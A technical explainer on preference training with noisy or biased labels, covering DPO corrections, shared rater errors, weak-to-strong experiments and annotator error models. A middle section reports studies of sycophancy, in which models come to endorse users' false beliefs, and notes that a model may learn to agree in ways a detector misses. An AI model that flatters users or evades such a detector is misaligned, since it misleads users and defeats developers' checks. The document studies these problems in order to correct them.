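(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(choice) − eL(opposite)] + e[(1 − e)L(opposite) − eL(choice)] = (1 − 2e)L(choice)

The two L(opposite) terms cancel. Dividing by 1 − 2e then makes the average equal to the ordinary DPO loss on labels with no reversals. The division restores the loss to its original scale without changing which language model has the lowest loss. Given enough data and the right value of e, robust DPO recovers the true gaps of 1 and 3.

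The table shows how hard one label pushes the gap towards the chosen answer, with e = 0.2 and β = 1:

| Current gap in favour of the chosen answer | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Robust DPO gives more weight to every label, including the wrong ones. It works because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, but it also amplifies chance variation. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as plain DPO needs with clean data, where e is the probability that a label is reversed. That is 2.8 times as many when e is 0.2 and 25 times when e is 0.4.

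In a test of robust DPO, GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference labels, each of which had a 40% chance of being reversed. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews. Plain DPO averaged 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, didn't find this advantage with a larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, and two public collections of preference labels. They told robust DPO exactly what share of labels they had reversed. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often the trained model's answer was more helpful than a reference answer:

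| Labels reversed | Anthropic HH: plain DPO | Anthropic HH: robust DPO | UltraFeedback: plain DPO | UltraFeedback: robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 60.3% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 81.6% | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 79.7% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

The datasets probably contained mistakes before anyone flipped a label. If so, robust DPO used too low an error rate, which may explain part of the disappointing result.

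Nishimori and colleagues propose symmetric losses, for which the penalties for a label and its reverse always add up to a constant, K. If a fraction e of labels is reversed at random, the average penalty is (1 − 2e)L + eK, where L is the average penalty without noise. The same model is therefore best for any e below one half, and developers don't need to know e. With 40% of labels reversed, one symmetric loss scored 82.1% and 60.7%, better than plain DPO. However, it can't recover the size of the gaps.

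All these corrections assume the same noise for every label. *RE-PO*, a paper on training with unreliable labels, criticises this assumption because raters differ in expertise and effort. Some newer methods let the flip rate vary.

### Why the right order may be enough

Randomly reversing two in five labels lowered plain DPO's results by only about 5 percentage points on each collection. Sun and colleagues argue that such tolerance can be expected because a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. If a chatbot generates several answers and shows the user the one with the highest score, shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't change which answer the user sees.

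Nishimori and colleagues prove a related result for training with a penalty on moving away from the starting model. If the reward model ranks all possible answers correctly, the trained model's answers have a higher true score on average than the starting model's. This is because training shifts probability towards answers that the reward model scores higher, and these are the better answers even if the gaps between their scores are the wrong size. The proof assumes that some answers are better than others and that the starting model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

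They also argue that training will rank answers correctly if more than half of the labels on every pair favour the better answer, given unlimited data, unrestricted scores and some chance of comparing every pair. The errors needn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula or symmetric noise. This is the best defence of standard training, because it allows errors that are far more common on some cases than on others, or that are all in the same direction.

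Random error also seems to increase the amount of data needed without lowering what training can eventually achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculated how much training can improve answers with a given number of comparisons. The best possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, until it is capped by the limit on how far the model may move. Error-free labels and labels with Bradley-Terry errors follow the same law, with only a different constant factor. The law also fitted their experiments, in which a large reward model supplied the labels in place of human raters. However, the noisy labels came from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the result doesn't cover other kinds of error.

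Preserving the order guarantees an improvement, but not the best model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and β is 1. A true gap of 3 should raise the odds of the better answer to 20 to 1, but noise shrinks the gap to 1.22, which raises them to only 3.4 to 1. Lowering β to 0.41 would correct this, but a true gap of 1 would need a β of 0.57, so no single value corrects both.

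A reward model also gets some pairs wrong, and it matters which ones. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of DPO. The version that ranked the most test pairs correctly got more of the close pairs right but fewer of the pairs with a clear winner. They warn that this tradeoff can make the trained model's answers worse.

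### What the defence requires

As in a majority vote, the better answer must win on each pair, not just on average. If raters had the clinicians' error rates, the patterns would compare like this:

| Pattern | Clinical example | Does the correct answer keep its majority? |
|---|---|---|
| Case-dependent error | Students missed uremia 38% of the time and a narrowed heart valve 3% | Yes, on both |
| Directional error | Pathologists graded ductal carcinoma in situ too mild 13% of the time and too severe 3% | Yes |
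| Error shared by most people | Students missed the rapid heart rhythm 82% of the time | No |

The cases in the last row break the defence, because more labels only make the reward model surer of the wrong order.

Developers can make one kind of rater bias harmless by showing answers in random order. If raters favour whichever answer they see first, the bias will then help the better answer half the time and hurt it half the time. Nishimori and colleagues show that this has the same effect as symmetric noise at the average error rate. They also mention raters who always favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's, but shuffling can't cancel that bias, because the style that attracts the raters is part of the answer itself.

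Even if most raters prefer the better answer in every pair, the Bradley-Terry model may rank the answers wrongly when raters compare the same answer with several others. Suppose A is the best of three answers, but its reasoning is so technical that only 51 of 100 raters prefer it to B, and only 51 prefer it to C. B is plainly better than C, and 99 of 100 raters prefer it. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks answers by their total wins. B has 148 and A has 102, so B scores about 0.7 higher than A, even though most raters preferred A to both B and C. Nishimori and colleagues' argument assumes each pair's gap can take its own best value, which is possible if each answer appears in only one pair, but in the InstructGPT rankings each answer appeared in several.

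Whether the reward model learns the correct ranking despite the noise also depends on which pairs raters compare. Suppose four answers have true scores of 7, 6, 3 and 0, and the noise reverses 20% of labels. Raters compare the best answer only with the worst, the second-best with the third, and the third with the worst. The reward model learns a gap of 1.38 between the best and worst answers. It learns a gap of 1.22 for each of the other two pairs, which puts the second-best answer 2.43 above the worst, and therefore above the best answer. Without the noise, the same comparisons would give the correct order. With the noise, enough direct comparisons of the top two would also rank them correctly.

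Real preference datasets leave out most of the possible comparisons. According to Sun and colleagues, developers typically have about half as many comparisons as answers, so the reward model has to infer most of the order from what the answers have in common. DPO may be especially sensitive to these omissions. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain that DPO needs labels covering every kind of answer the model might give, because it learns from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning generates new answers during training, so it can work with labels that cover the kinds of answers a good model would give.

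Pukdee and colleagues measured the effect of coverage by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public collections and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose collection. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The models trained on two collections that emphasize safety scored 74% and 75%. The model trained on the fourth collection, which covered the test comparisons better, scored 78%, although it learned smaller gaps.

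Learning the correct order also requires enough labels. Pukdee and colleagues show that a model orders two answers correctly when its error in estimating the gap between them is smaller than the gap itself. Noise shrinks the gap, so the estimate has to be more precise. Nishimori and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was usually preferred. With the standard loss, it ranked 90% of new pairs correctly when they added no noise, but only 58% when they reversed 40% of the labels. In theory the noise should not have changed the order, but the network had too few labels to learn it.

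Finally, the reward model must be flexible enough to represent the correct ranking. Suppose that in 90 of every 100 pairs the user has a minor complaint and the calm answer is better, while in the other 10 the user has an emergency and the alarming answer is better. Raters choose correctly 80% of the time in both situations, so they choose the calm answer 74% of the time overall. A reward model that can only give calmness a single weight, regardless of the symptoms, will learn a positive weight and rank the calm answer higher in every emergency, even though most raters chose the alarming one.

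A more flexible model can still fail if raters' errors depend on features of the answers. Suppose raters choose the accurate answer 90% of the time when it is also the calmer one, but only 60% of the time when it is the more alarming one. A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of accuracy and calmness fits these rates exactly with weights of 1.30 for accuracy and 0.90 for calmness. It ranks all the training pairs correctly. But if the answers in a new pair differ only half as much in accuracy, and the less accurate one is calmer, the more accurate answer gains 0.65 for accuracy while the other gains 0.90 for calmness. The reward model then scores the less accurate answer higher.

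Unreliable labels from people and AI models may violate several of these conditions at once. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated poor supervision by having small language models and people with little time supply both the example answers and the comparisons. Training on the example answers still helped somewhat, but DPO on the comparisons did not improve the models further.

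## How errors that raters share change the learned reward

Standard training can tolerate many wrong labels, but not an error that most raters share. The argument that such an error ends up in the learned scores has three premises:

- Raters tend to overrate one kind of answer relative to another.
- The reward model can represent the difference between the two kinds, so it can score them differently.
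- Training fits the reward model to the labels.

If all three hold, as labels accumulate, the learned gap between two answers approaches the true gap plus the raters' shared error about it.

### A shared pull of 1.5 points

In the chest-pain example, suppose again that the answer naming a collapsed lung is truly 1 point better than the one naming a pulled muscle, so 73% of raters would choose it if their errors were only random. Suppose also that a pulled muscle is the more familiar diagnosis, which makes the answer naming it seem 1.5 points better to every rater than it is. The correct answer then seems half a point worse (1 − 1.5 = −0.5), and only 38% of raters choose it. The reward model learns only from these choices, and a gap of −0.5 fits them best.

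More labels only make this result more certain. With 100 labels on the pair, the chance that most of them favour the correct answer is below 1%.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters' errors are centred on zero. When raters share an error, this assumption fails, and training adds the shared error to the score. The error affects a comparison only if it differs between the two answers. If raters overrated both answers by 1.5 because both sounded confident, the errors would cancel.

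The table shows how the result depends on the size of the pull. The last column applies a correction for symmetric noise, on the mistaken assumption that 20% of the labels were reversed at random:

| Shared pull towards the wrong answer | Raters who choose correctly | Learned gap | Learned gap after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
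| 1.5 | 38% | −0.50 | −0.87 |

When raters share a bias toward the worse of two responses, the learned reward becomes less accurate. It still ranks the two correctly if the bias is smaller than the true difference in quality between them, but a larger bias reverses the ranking.

The number of raters who feel the pull also matters. If half of them felt a pull of 3 points and the rest felt none, the average would still be 1.5, but 43% would choose correctly and the learned gap would be −0.30. If a quarter felt a pull of 6 points and the rest felt none, 55% would choose correctly, and the reward model would get the order right. Each rater has one vote per pair, however strong their error, so a mild error that all raters share can distort the learned reward more than a severe error confined to a minority.

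The reinforcement learning step doesn't remove a shared error either. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, analysed REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that lets a model try something, observes the reward and estimates how to adjust the model. If the rewards contain random errors that average zero, the estimate is still right on average. If they contain a systematic error, the estimate's average squared error after K trials is

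V/K + D²

Here V is the variance of the estimate from one trial, and D is the size of the shift that the systematic error causes. More trials shrink V/K but not D. D is zero if the error adds the same amount to every reward, as with two equally overrated answers.

### Correcting for the wrong kind of error

Robust DPO and similar corrections assume that random reversals have pulled the vote towards an even split, so they move it back away from one. If 20% of labels were reversed at random, a recorded share of 38% for the correct answer would mean that only (0.38 − 0.20)/0.60, or about 30%, of raters had chosen it, which corresponds to a gap of −0.87. The correction makes the mistake larger because it moves the gap further from zero in whichever direction the labels already lean.

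The correction does more harm when the assumed flip rate is higher. At 30%, the corrected gap is −1.43. At 38%, the correction counts every vote for the right answer as a recording error, and no finite gap is low enough to fit the corrected votes.

Suppose instead that 20% of the labels really are reversed, in addition to the shared pull. About 43% of the labels then favour the correct answer, and uncorrected training learns a gap of −0.30. The correction restores the gap to −0.5. It recovers the raters' choices, as its designers intended, but those choices still favour the wrong answer.

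The next table follows each reward into the language model. It assumes that the model started out giving the two answers equally often, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from that starting point:

| Reward used in training | Gap | Correct answer's share, β = 1 | Correct answer's share, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1.00 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| Uncorrected labels | −0.50 | 38% | 0.7% |
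| Robust correction, 20% | −0.87 | 30% | 0.02% |
| Conservative correction, 20% | −0.30 | 43% | 5% |

Conservative DPO does the least harm here because it shrinks every gap, including the mistaken ones, but it still favours the pulled muscle.

### Whether a model learns its teachers' errors

A reward model can reproduce an error only if it can predict from its input where the error occurs. Much of the evidence on this comes from weak-to-strong experiments, in which a larger model (the student) trains on labels from a smaller one (the teacher). The teacher represents a person with less knowledge than the model being trained.

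In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2023, OpenAI researchers used models from the GPT-4 family. The students usually became more accurate than their teachers. The researchers compared each teacher's accuracy with the accuracy its student would have reached with correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the student closed. The largest students often closed more than half of it on ordinary language tasks, but students closed only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

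The researchers then varied the kind of error while holding the labels' accuracy fixed. They used a simple classifier for science questions:

| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| Errors of a teacher that used some of the student's own features, so the student could imitate it | Little improvement on the labels |
| Random reversals | Much higher accuracy than the labels |

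In a third version, they randomly reversed some of the labels from the teacher whose errors the student could imitate. The student was about as accurate as that teacher had been before the reversals. Training had averaged out the random errors and kept the imitable ones, as expected from the shared-error argument.

In another test, each question included the teacher's verdict, which made it trivial for students to imitate the teacher. Students then closed about 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

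More encouragingly, larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. But the teachers were language models, and the researchers warned that a very capable model might predict human mistakes much better than their students predicted a smaller model's mistakes.

The experiments also show that how closely a model fits the errors in its labels can depend on how long it trains. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the data once, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have closed about another 5 percentage points of the gap on the preference task, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct labels.

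### Why students correct some errors and keep others

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, attribute the students' success to the correctly labelled examples that resemble each mislabelled one. Suppose a few questions about chest pain have the wrong label, but many similar questions have the right one. A student that treats similar questions alike can't fit the wrong labels without also getting the correctly labelled questions wrong, so it does better to ignore the wrong labels. But if raters prefer the diagnosis of a pulled muscle for every young patient with one-sided chest pain, the mislabelled questions have no similar, correctly labelled questions to counteract the error.

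Lang and colleagues also object to treating a teacher's errors as noise. Their teachers always give the same label to the same input, so the flip rate on each item is either 0 or 1. Human raters are less consistent, but the difference is small on questions that mislead most people.

Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a teacher is. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for linear students that learn numerical scores. In the main case they study, the student's error consists of the part of the truth it can't represent and the part of its teachers' errors that it can. In their two hypothetical examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5. The student's is 3 if it can't represent the teachers' largest error, and 6, worse than the teachers' own, if it can. The proof doesn't cover comparisons between answers or the full training of a neural network.

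How much a student learns from a teacher also depends on what the student already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) discusses how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. It proposes that the two know different things, so each can fill some of the other's gaps. On this account, if a rater and a model both overlook the same disease, neither can help the other recognize it.

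Some errors come from relying on a cue that is usually reliable. A classifier that has seen mostly cows in pastures and camels in deserts may go by the background and mistake a cow on sand for a camel. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses what a student model learns from the labels of such a classifier, its teacher. If unusual cases are as common in the student's data as they were in the teacher's, the student always improves on the teacher, given enough labels. If they are more or less common, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels. Raters could be in the second situation if most of the chest pain they have seen was muscular but the prompts they rate include many emergencies.

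The same paper proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which helped on several image benchmarks. This seems unlikely to work where the student has confidently learned the raters' mistake.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that "agree with the user" is a simple rule that can account for many labels at once, whereas reproducing scattered errors takes a complicated rule. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and deliberately made the reward favour agreement. Approving a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, and rejecting one earned 1 point.

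After this training, the model wrongly approved the user's sum in 47.9% of problems, compared with 47.4% before, so the training failed to correct this error but didn't cause it. In another version, each prompt described how easily the evaluator would accept a wrong answer. When the team tested this model with a description of a strict evaluator, the rate fell to 21.6% on average over nine runs, although three of the runs hardly improved. The team had set each evaluator's suggestibility themselves, but developers using this method would have to estimate it for human raters.

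### When raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. If the user with chest pain adds that it is probably a pulled muscle, some answers will agree and others will correct the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes agreement more common.

They consider all pairs that consist of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, weighted by how often the starting model would write them. If P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a pair, their measure of bias is

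B = the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs

With unlimited labels that fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers score exactly B higher on average than correcting ones. The best-fitting gap for each pair is ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer, and B is the average of these gaps. In the chest-pain example, 62% of raters prefer the pulled-muscle answer, so the gap for that pair is about 0.5.

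Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose 90% of them each win 60% of the votes against any correction, while the other 10% are reckless and win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all votes, but B is about −0.09 because the reckless answers score low enough to pull the average below that of corrections.

The sign of B is also a less reliable guide to whether the learned scores favour agreement when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the learned scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove this can't happen if B is large compared with the reward model's prediction errors. For example, if all vote shares lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the learned advantage of agreement is at least B − 0.22.

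Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they haven't tested this.

### How optimization amplifies a small bias

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β). Agreement rises to 41% when β is 1 and to 98% when β is 0.1, although raters preferred the agreeing answer only 62% of the time.

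Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify when the starting model has learned the answer and so hardly ever agrees. This protection weakens as β falls. With the same reward gap, a model that agrees 1% of the time before training would agree less than 2% of the time after training at a β of 1, but 60% of the time at a β of 0.1.

When scores vary within each group, the difference between the groups' average scores predicts the direction of change only if the optimization is weak. In general, training makes agreement more common if the average of exp(score/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. A smaller β means stronger optimization, which gives more influence to the highest scores. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 3. Training increases agreement when β is 1 but reduces it when β is 0.5, because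 the few high-scoring corrections then raise the average of exp(score/β) for corrections above that for agreeing answers.

The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a doubtful suggestion or an objection. A language model wrote 64 answers to each question that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, trained on human preferences, then scored the answers. The supportive answers had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The largest reward model, with about 7 billion parameters, did no better than one with 0.4 billion.

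The team then had a separate language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer's agreement with the user changed in the predicted direction, becoming more frequent on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less frequent on the others.

The experiment is weaker evidence about where the bias came from, because it measured reward models and not the raters behind them. The two sets of answers followed different instructions, so the reward models may have scored the supportive answers higher for their encouraging tone and not for the agreement itself. Some prompts didn't involve a false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. On most prompts, the reward models scored correction higher, so they don't always reward agreement.

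### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to training that would stop agreement from increasing. Developers subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = β × ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative

M₁ is the average of exp(score/β) for agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average for correcting ones. If all agreeing answers score 0.5 too high relative to corrections, the penalty is 0.5, and a model that agreed 30% of the time before training still does afterwards. Among trained models that agree no more often than the starting model did, the penalized model is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

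But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. If a correction is truly better by 1 point, training on the true scores with a β of 1 would cut agreement from 30% to 14%, while the penalty leaves it at 30%.

The penalty also requires a detector that can recognize agreement, which users and models often express indirectly. A language model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. A harder problem is that the penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. This is easy for trivia questions with published answers, but when most raters get a medical question wrong, they lack the knowledge to identify the false belief.

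The team didn't test the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment that reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward, but they say nobody has yet measured whether their smaller correction preserves more of what training is meant to achieve.

### How much a slightly wrong model of people matters

No model of how raters choose will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, using demonstrations instead of preference labels. In this setting, a person performs a task, and a program infers what the person wanted by assuming that people choose better actions more often.

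Their pessimistic result is that an arbitrarily small bias can ruin the inference. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, they construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards, so it can be arbitrarily large if the range of possible rewards is unlimited.

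In this construction, the imaginary person under certain rewards strongly favours a tiny range of actions around each recorded one. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, yet they contain every recorded action. The recordings are therefore strong evidence for those rewards, but a program that doesn't account for the bias will miss this evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice, because a real person's biases wouldn't line up so neatly with the recorded actions.

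Their optimistic result excludes such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more popular again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far people's actual choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and c measures how sharply behaviour differs between nearby rewards. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, although it seems natural.

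The same inequality holds in the chest-pain example, yet the reward model still prefers the wrong diagnosis. The Bradley-Terry model with the true gap predicts that 73% of raters choose correctly, but only 38% do, a divergence of 0.27. Over gaps between −0.5 and 1, c is about 0.2, so the squared error can be at most 2.8. The actual squared error is 1.5², or 2.25, which is within the limit. A limit on the size of the error guarantees the correct order only if the limit is smaller than the true gap between the answers.

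Hong and colleagues tested the optimistic result in simple navigation tasks and in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the effects of their actions or cared too much about immediate rewards. The team also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong landing spot from these recordings. Its inferences became more accurate as the team made the assumed player more like the real ones, and small errors in the model of the player never caused large errors in the inferred goal.

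These conditions were favourable because the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the pad, whereas a reward model for chatbot answers has to learn far more. The team measured errors in the reward rather than in the resulting behaviour, because in some environments a small error in the reward can change behaviour drastically.

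## Error models that replace a single error rate

Robust DPO and the other corrections for symmetric noise describe all the mistakes in a dataset with one number, the flip rate. One number can't describe the clinicians' errors, because they depended heavily on the case and often leaned in one direction. Some researchers have therefore modeled separate error rates for each rater, and others have modeled an error rate for each pair of answers.

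### A table of errors for each rater

The oldest of these models comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) dealt with mistakes in patients' records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answer for any patient.

Their model gives every rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label when each label is in fact correct. Here is one for an imaginary lenient rater who approves or rejects single answers from a chatbot:

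| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is good | 95% | 5% |
| Answer is bad | 60% | 40% |

Suppose this rater reads 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. The rater approves 155 of them, of which 95 are good, so an approval raises the chance that an answer is good from 50% to only 61%. A rejection is much more informative, because only 5 of the 45 rejected answers are good, which lowers the chance to 11%.

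A model with one accuracy per rater would miss this difference. The rater is right about 135 of the 200 answers, or 67.5%, so the model would put the chance that an answer is good at 67.5% after an approval and 32.5% after a rejection. This gives too much weight to approvals and too little to rejections.

### Estimating the tables when nobody knows the answers

To fill in a rater's table, we need to know which answers are good, and to work out which answers are good, we need to know how far to trust each rater. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets around this by alternating between the two:

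1. Start with a rough guess, such as the share of raters who approved each answer, and treat it as the chance that the answer is good.
2. Use these chances to estimate each rater's table, and the overall share of good answers.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the chance that each answer is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 counts each answer as a fraction of a good answer and a fraction of a bad one. Suppose the lenient rater has judged four answers whose current chances of being good are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and approved the first three. The four answers add up to 2.2 good answers, and the three approved ones add up to 2.0, so the rater's approval rate for good answers is 2.0/2.2, or 91%. The four also add up to 1.8 bad answers, and the rater approved 1.0 of those, or 56%.

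Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose two lenient raters, whose approval rates are in the table above, approve an answer, and a careful rater, who approves 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, rejects it. If the answer is good, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.09. If it is bad, the probability is 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.90, or 0.32. If good and bad answers are equally common, the chance that this one is good is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.32), or about 22%, even though a majority vote would approve it.

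Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as slow but sure. Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, but it can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions without being the best overall.

The method can find directional errors. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts it to an AI system that looks at several views of each tissue slide and names the organ. Without using any correct labels, the algorithm recovered the system's main misreadings, such as taking heart for muscle and spleen for esophagus. The rater was a machine rather than a person, and the case was favourable because the calculation began with a separate starting estimate for each slide instead of the same one for all of them.

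### What a rater's table leaves out

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states three assumptions behind the tables: each rater behaves the same way throughout, the correct label is the only feature of an item that affects the rater's label, and, among items with the same correct label, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

The second assumption rules out most case-dependent error. The lenient rater has a 60% chance of approving any bad answer, whether the mistake is obvious or subtle. A table with a row for each disease could record that students usually miss a certain heart rhythm, but it would give the same error rate for a textbook case of that rhythm and a confusing one.

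The third assumption seems to fail for Piepkorn and colleagues' skin biopsies, where pathologists' errors clustered on certain melanomas. When errors cluster, a model that assumes independence gives overconfident estimates. Three independent approvals from lenient raters raise the chance that an answer is good to 80%. But if all three raters always respond to the same cue, the second and third approvals add nothing, and the chance stays at the 61% given by one approval.

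The tables also need a lot of data. With K possible labels, each rater's table has K(K − 1) separate error rates to estimate, according to *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013). That is 2 per rater for approving or rejecting and 20 per rater for the five grades of skin biopsy, or 3,740 for all 187 pathologists. Tables for raters who have judged few items can mostly reflect chance. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) tries to reduce this overfitting with a single table for all raters, and with a hybrid of shared and individual tables.

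Using one shared table for all raters loses little when the raters are similar. For example, the physicians who graded answers for HealthBench were about equally lenient, so a separate table for each physician would have added little. A shared table can still represent the direction of errors, since all the raters may lean the same way.

Preference labels are usually "A is better" and "B is better", where A is whichever answer comes first. A confusion matrix for these labels can show that a rater favours the first answer, but not that the rater favours calm answers, because the calm answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. To detect a preference for calm answers, developers would have to relabel each pair as "the calmer answer is better" or "the more alarming answer is better".

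### Skill, leniency and difficulty

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, describes the lenient rater in a different way. The rater gets a noisy impression of each answer's quality and approves the answer if the impression is above a threshold. Skill is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad answers, in standard deviations of the noise:

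skill = z(approval rate for good answers) − z(approval rate for bad answers)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The lenient rater's skill is z(0.95) − z(0.60) = 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. The rater's threshold is about 0.95 standard deviations below the neutral point, which is halfway between good and bad answers.

With the same skill and a neutral threshold, the rater would be right about 76% of the time instead of 67.5%. So part of the apparent inaccuracy is due to leniency, which would be easier to fix than low skill. A developer might reduce leniency with clearer instructions.

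In a direct comparison, leniency should cancel out, because it raises the rater's opinion of both answers equally. If the noise is independent for each answer, the same rater would pick a good answer over a bad one about 84% of the time. A threshold that differs between kinds of answer, such as a lower one for calm answers, does not cancel out.

For two labels, a signal detection model has two parameters per rater, the same as a confusion matrix, so it explains the errors differently but can't represent any error pattern that the matrix can't. It needs fewer parameters than the matrix when there are more labels. For the five grades of skin biopsy, a version of the model could describe each pathologist with one skill parameter and four thresholds instead of 20 error rates.

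None of this allows for some cases being harder than others. GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds difficulty:

P(rater is correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × ease))

GLAD assigns each rater a skill and each case an ease. For students with a skill of 1, the error rates in Munich imply an ease of 3.3 for the narrowed heart valve and 0.5 for uremia. The rapid heart rhythm, which most students missed, would need an ease of −1.5, but GLAD allows only positive values. A rater with positive skill is therefore right more than half the time on every case, however hard. Giving the students negative skill wouldn't help, because then most of them should have missed the heart valve too. GLAD can represent hard cases but not misleading ones, and it doesn't represent the direction of errors.

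Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, brings differences between raters into the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A, a rater with reliability η chooses A with probability

ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P)

This is symmetric noise with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each rater. When the score gap is 3, a rater with an η of 1 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and one with an η of 0.6 picks it 59% of the time. The model can discount careless raters and reverse the votes of someone who consistently chooses the worse answer. But the case affects a rater's choice only through the score gap, and a rater's flips are equally likely in both directions.

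### Confusion matrices with real preference labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to chatbot training. In its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), each rater has a table with three labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie). The EM algorithm estimates the tables and the most probable label for each pair. RGPO then drops the pairs whose most probable label is a tie and uses the rest for DPO.

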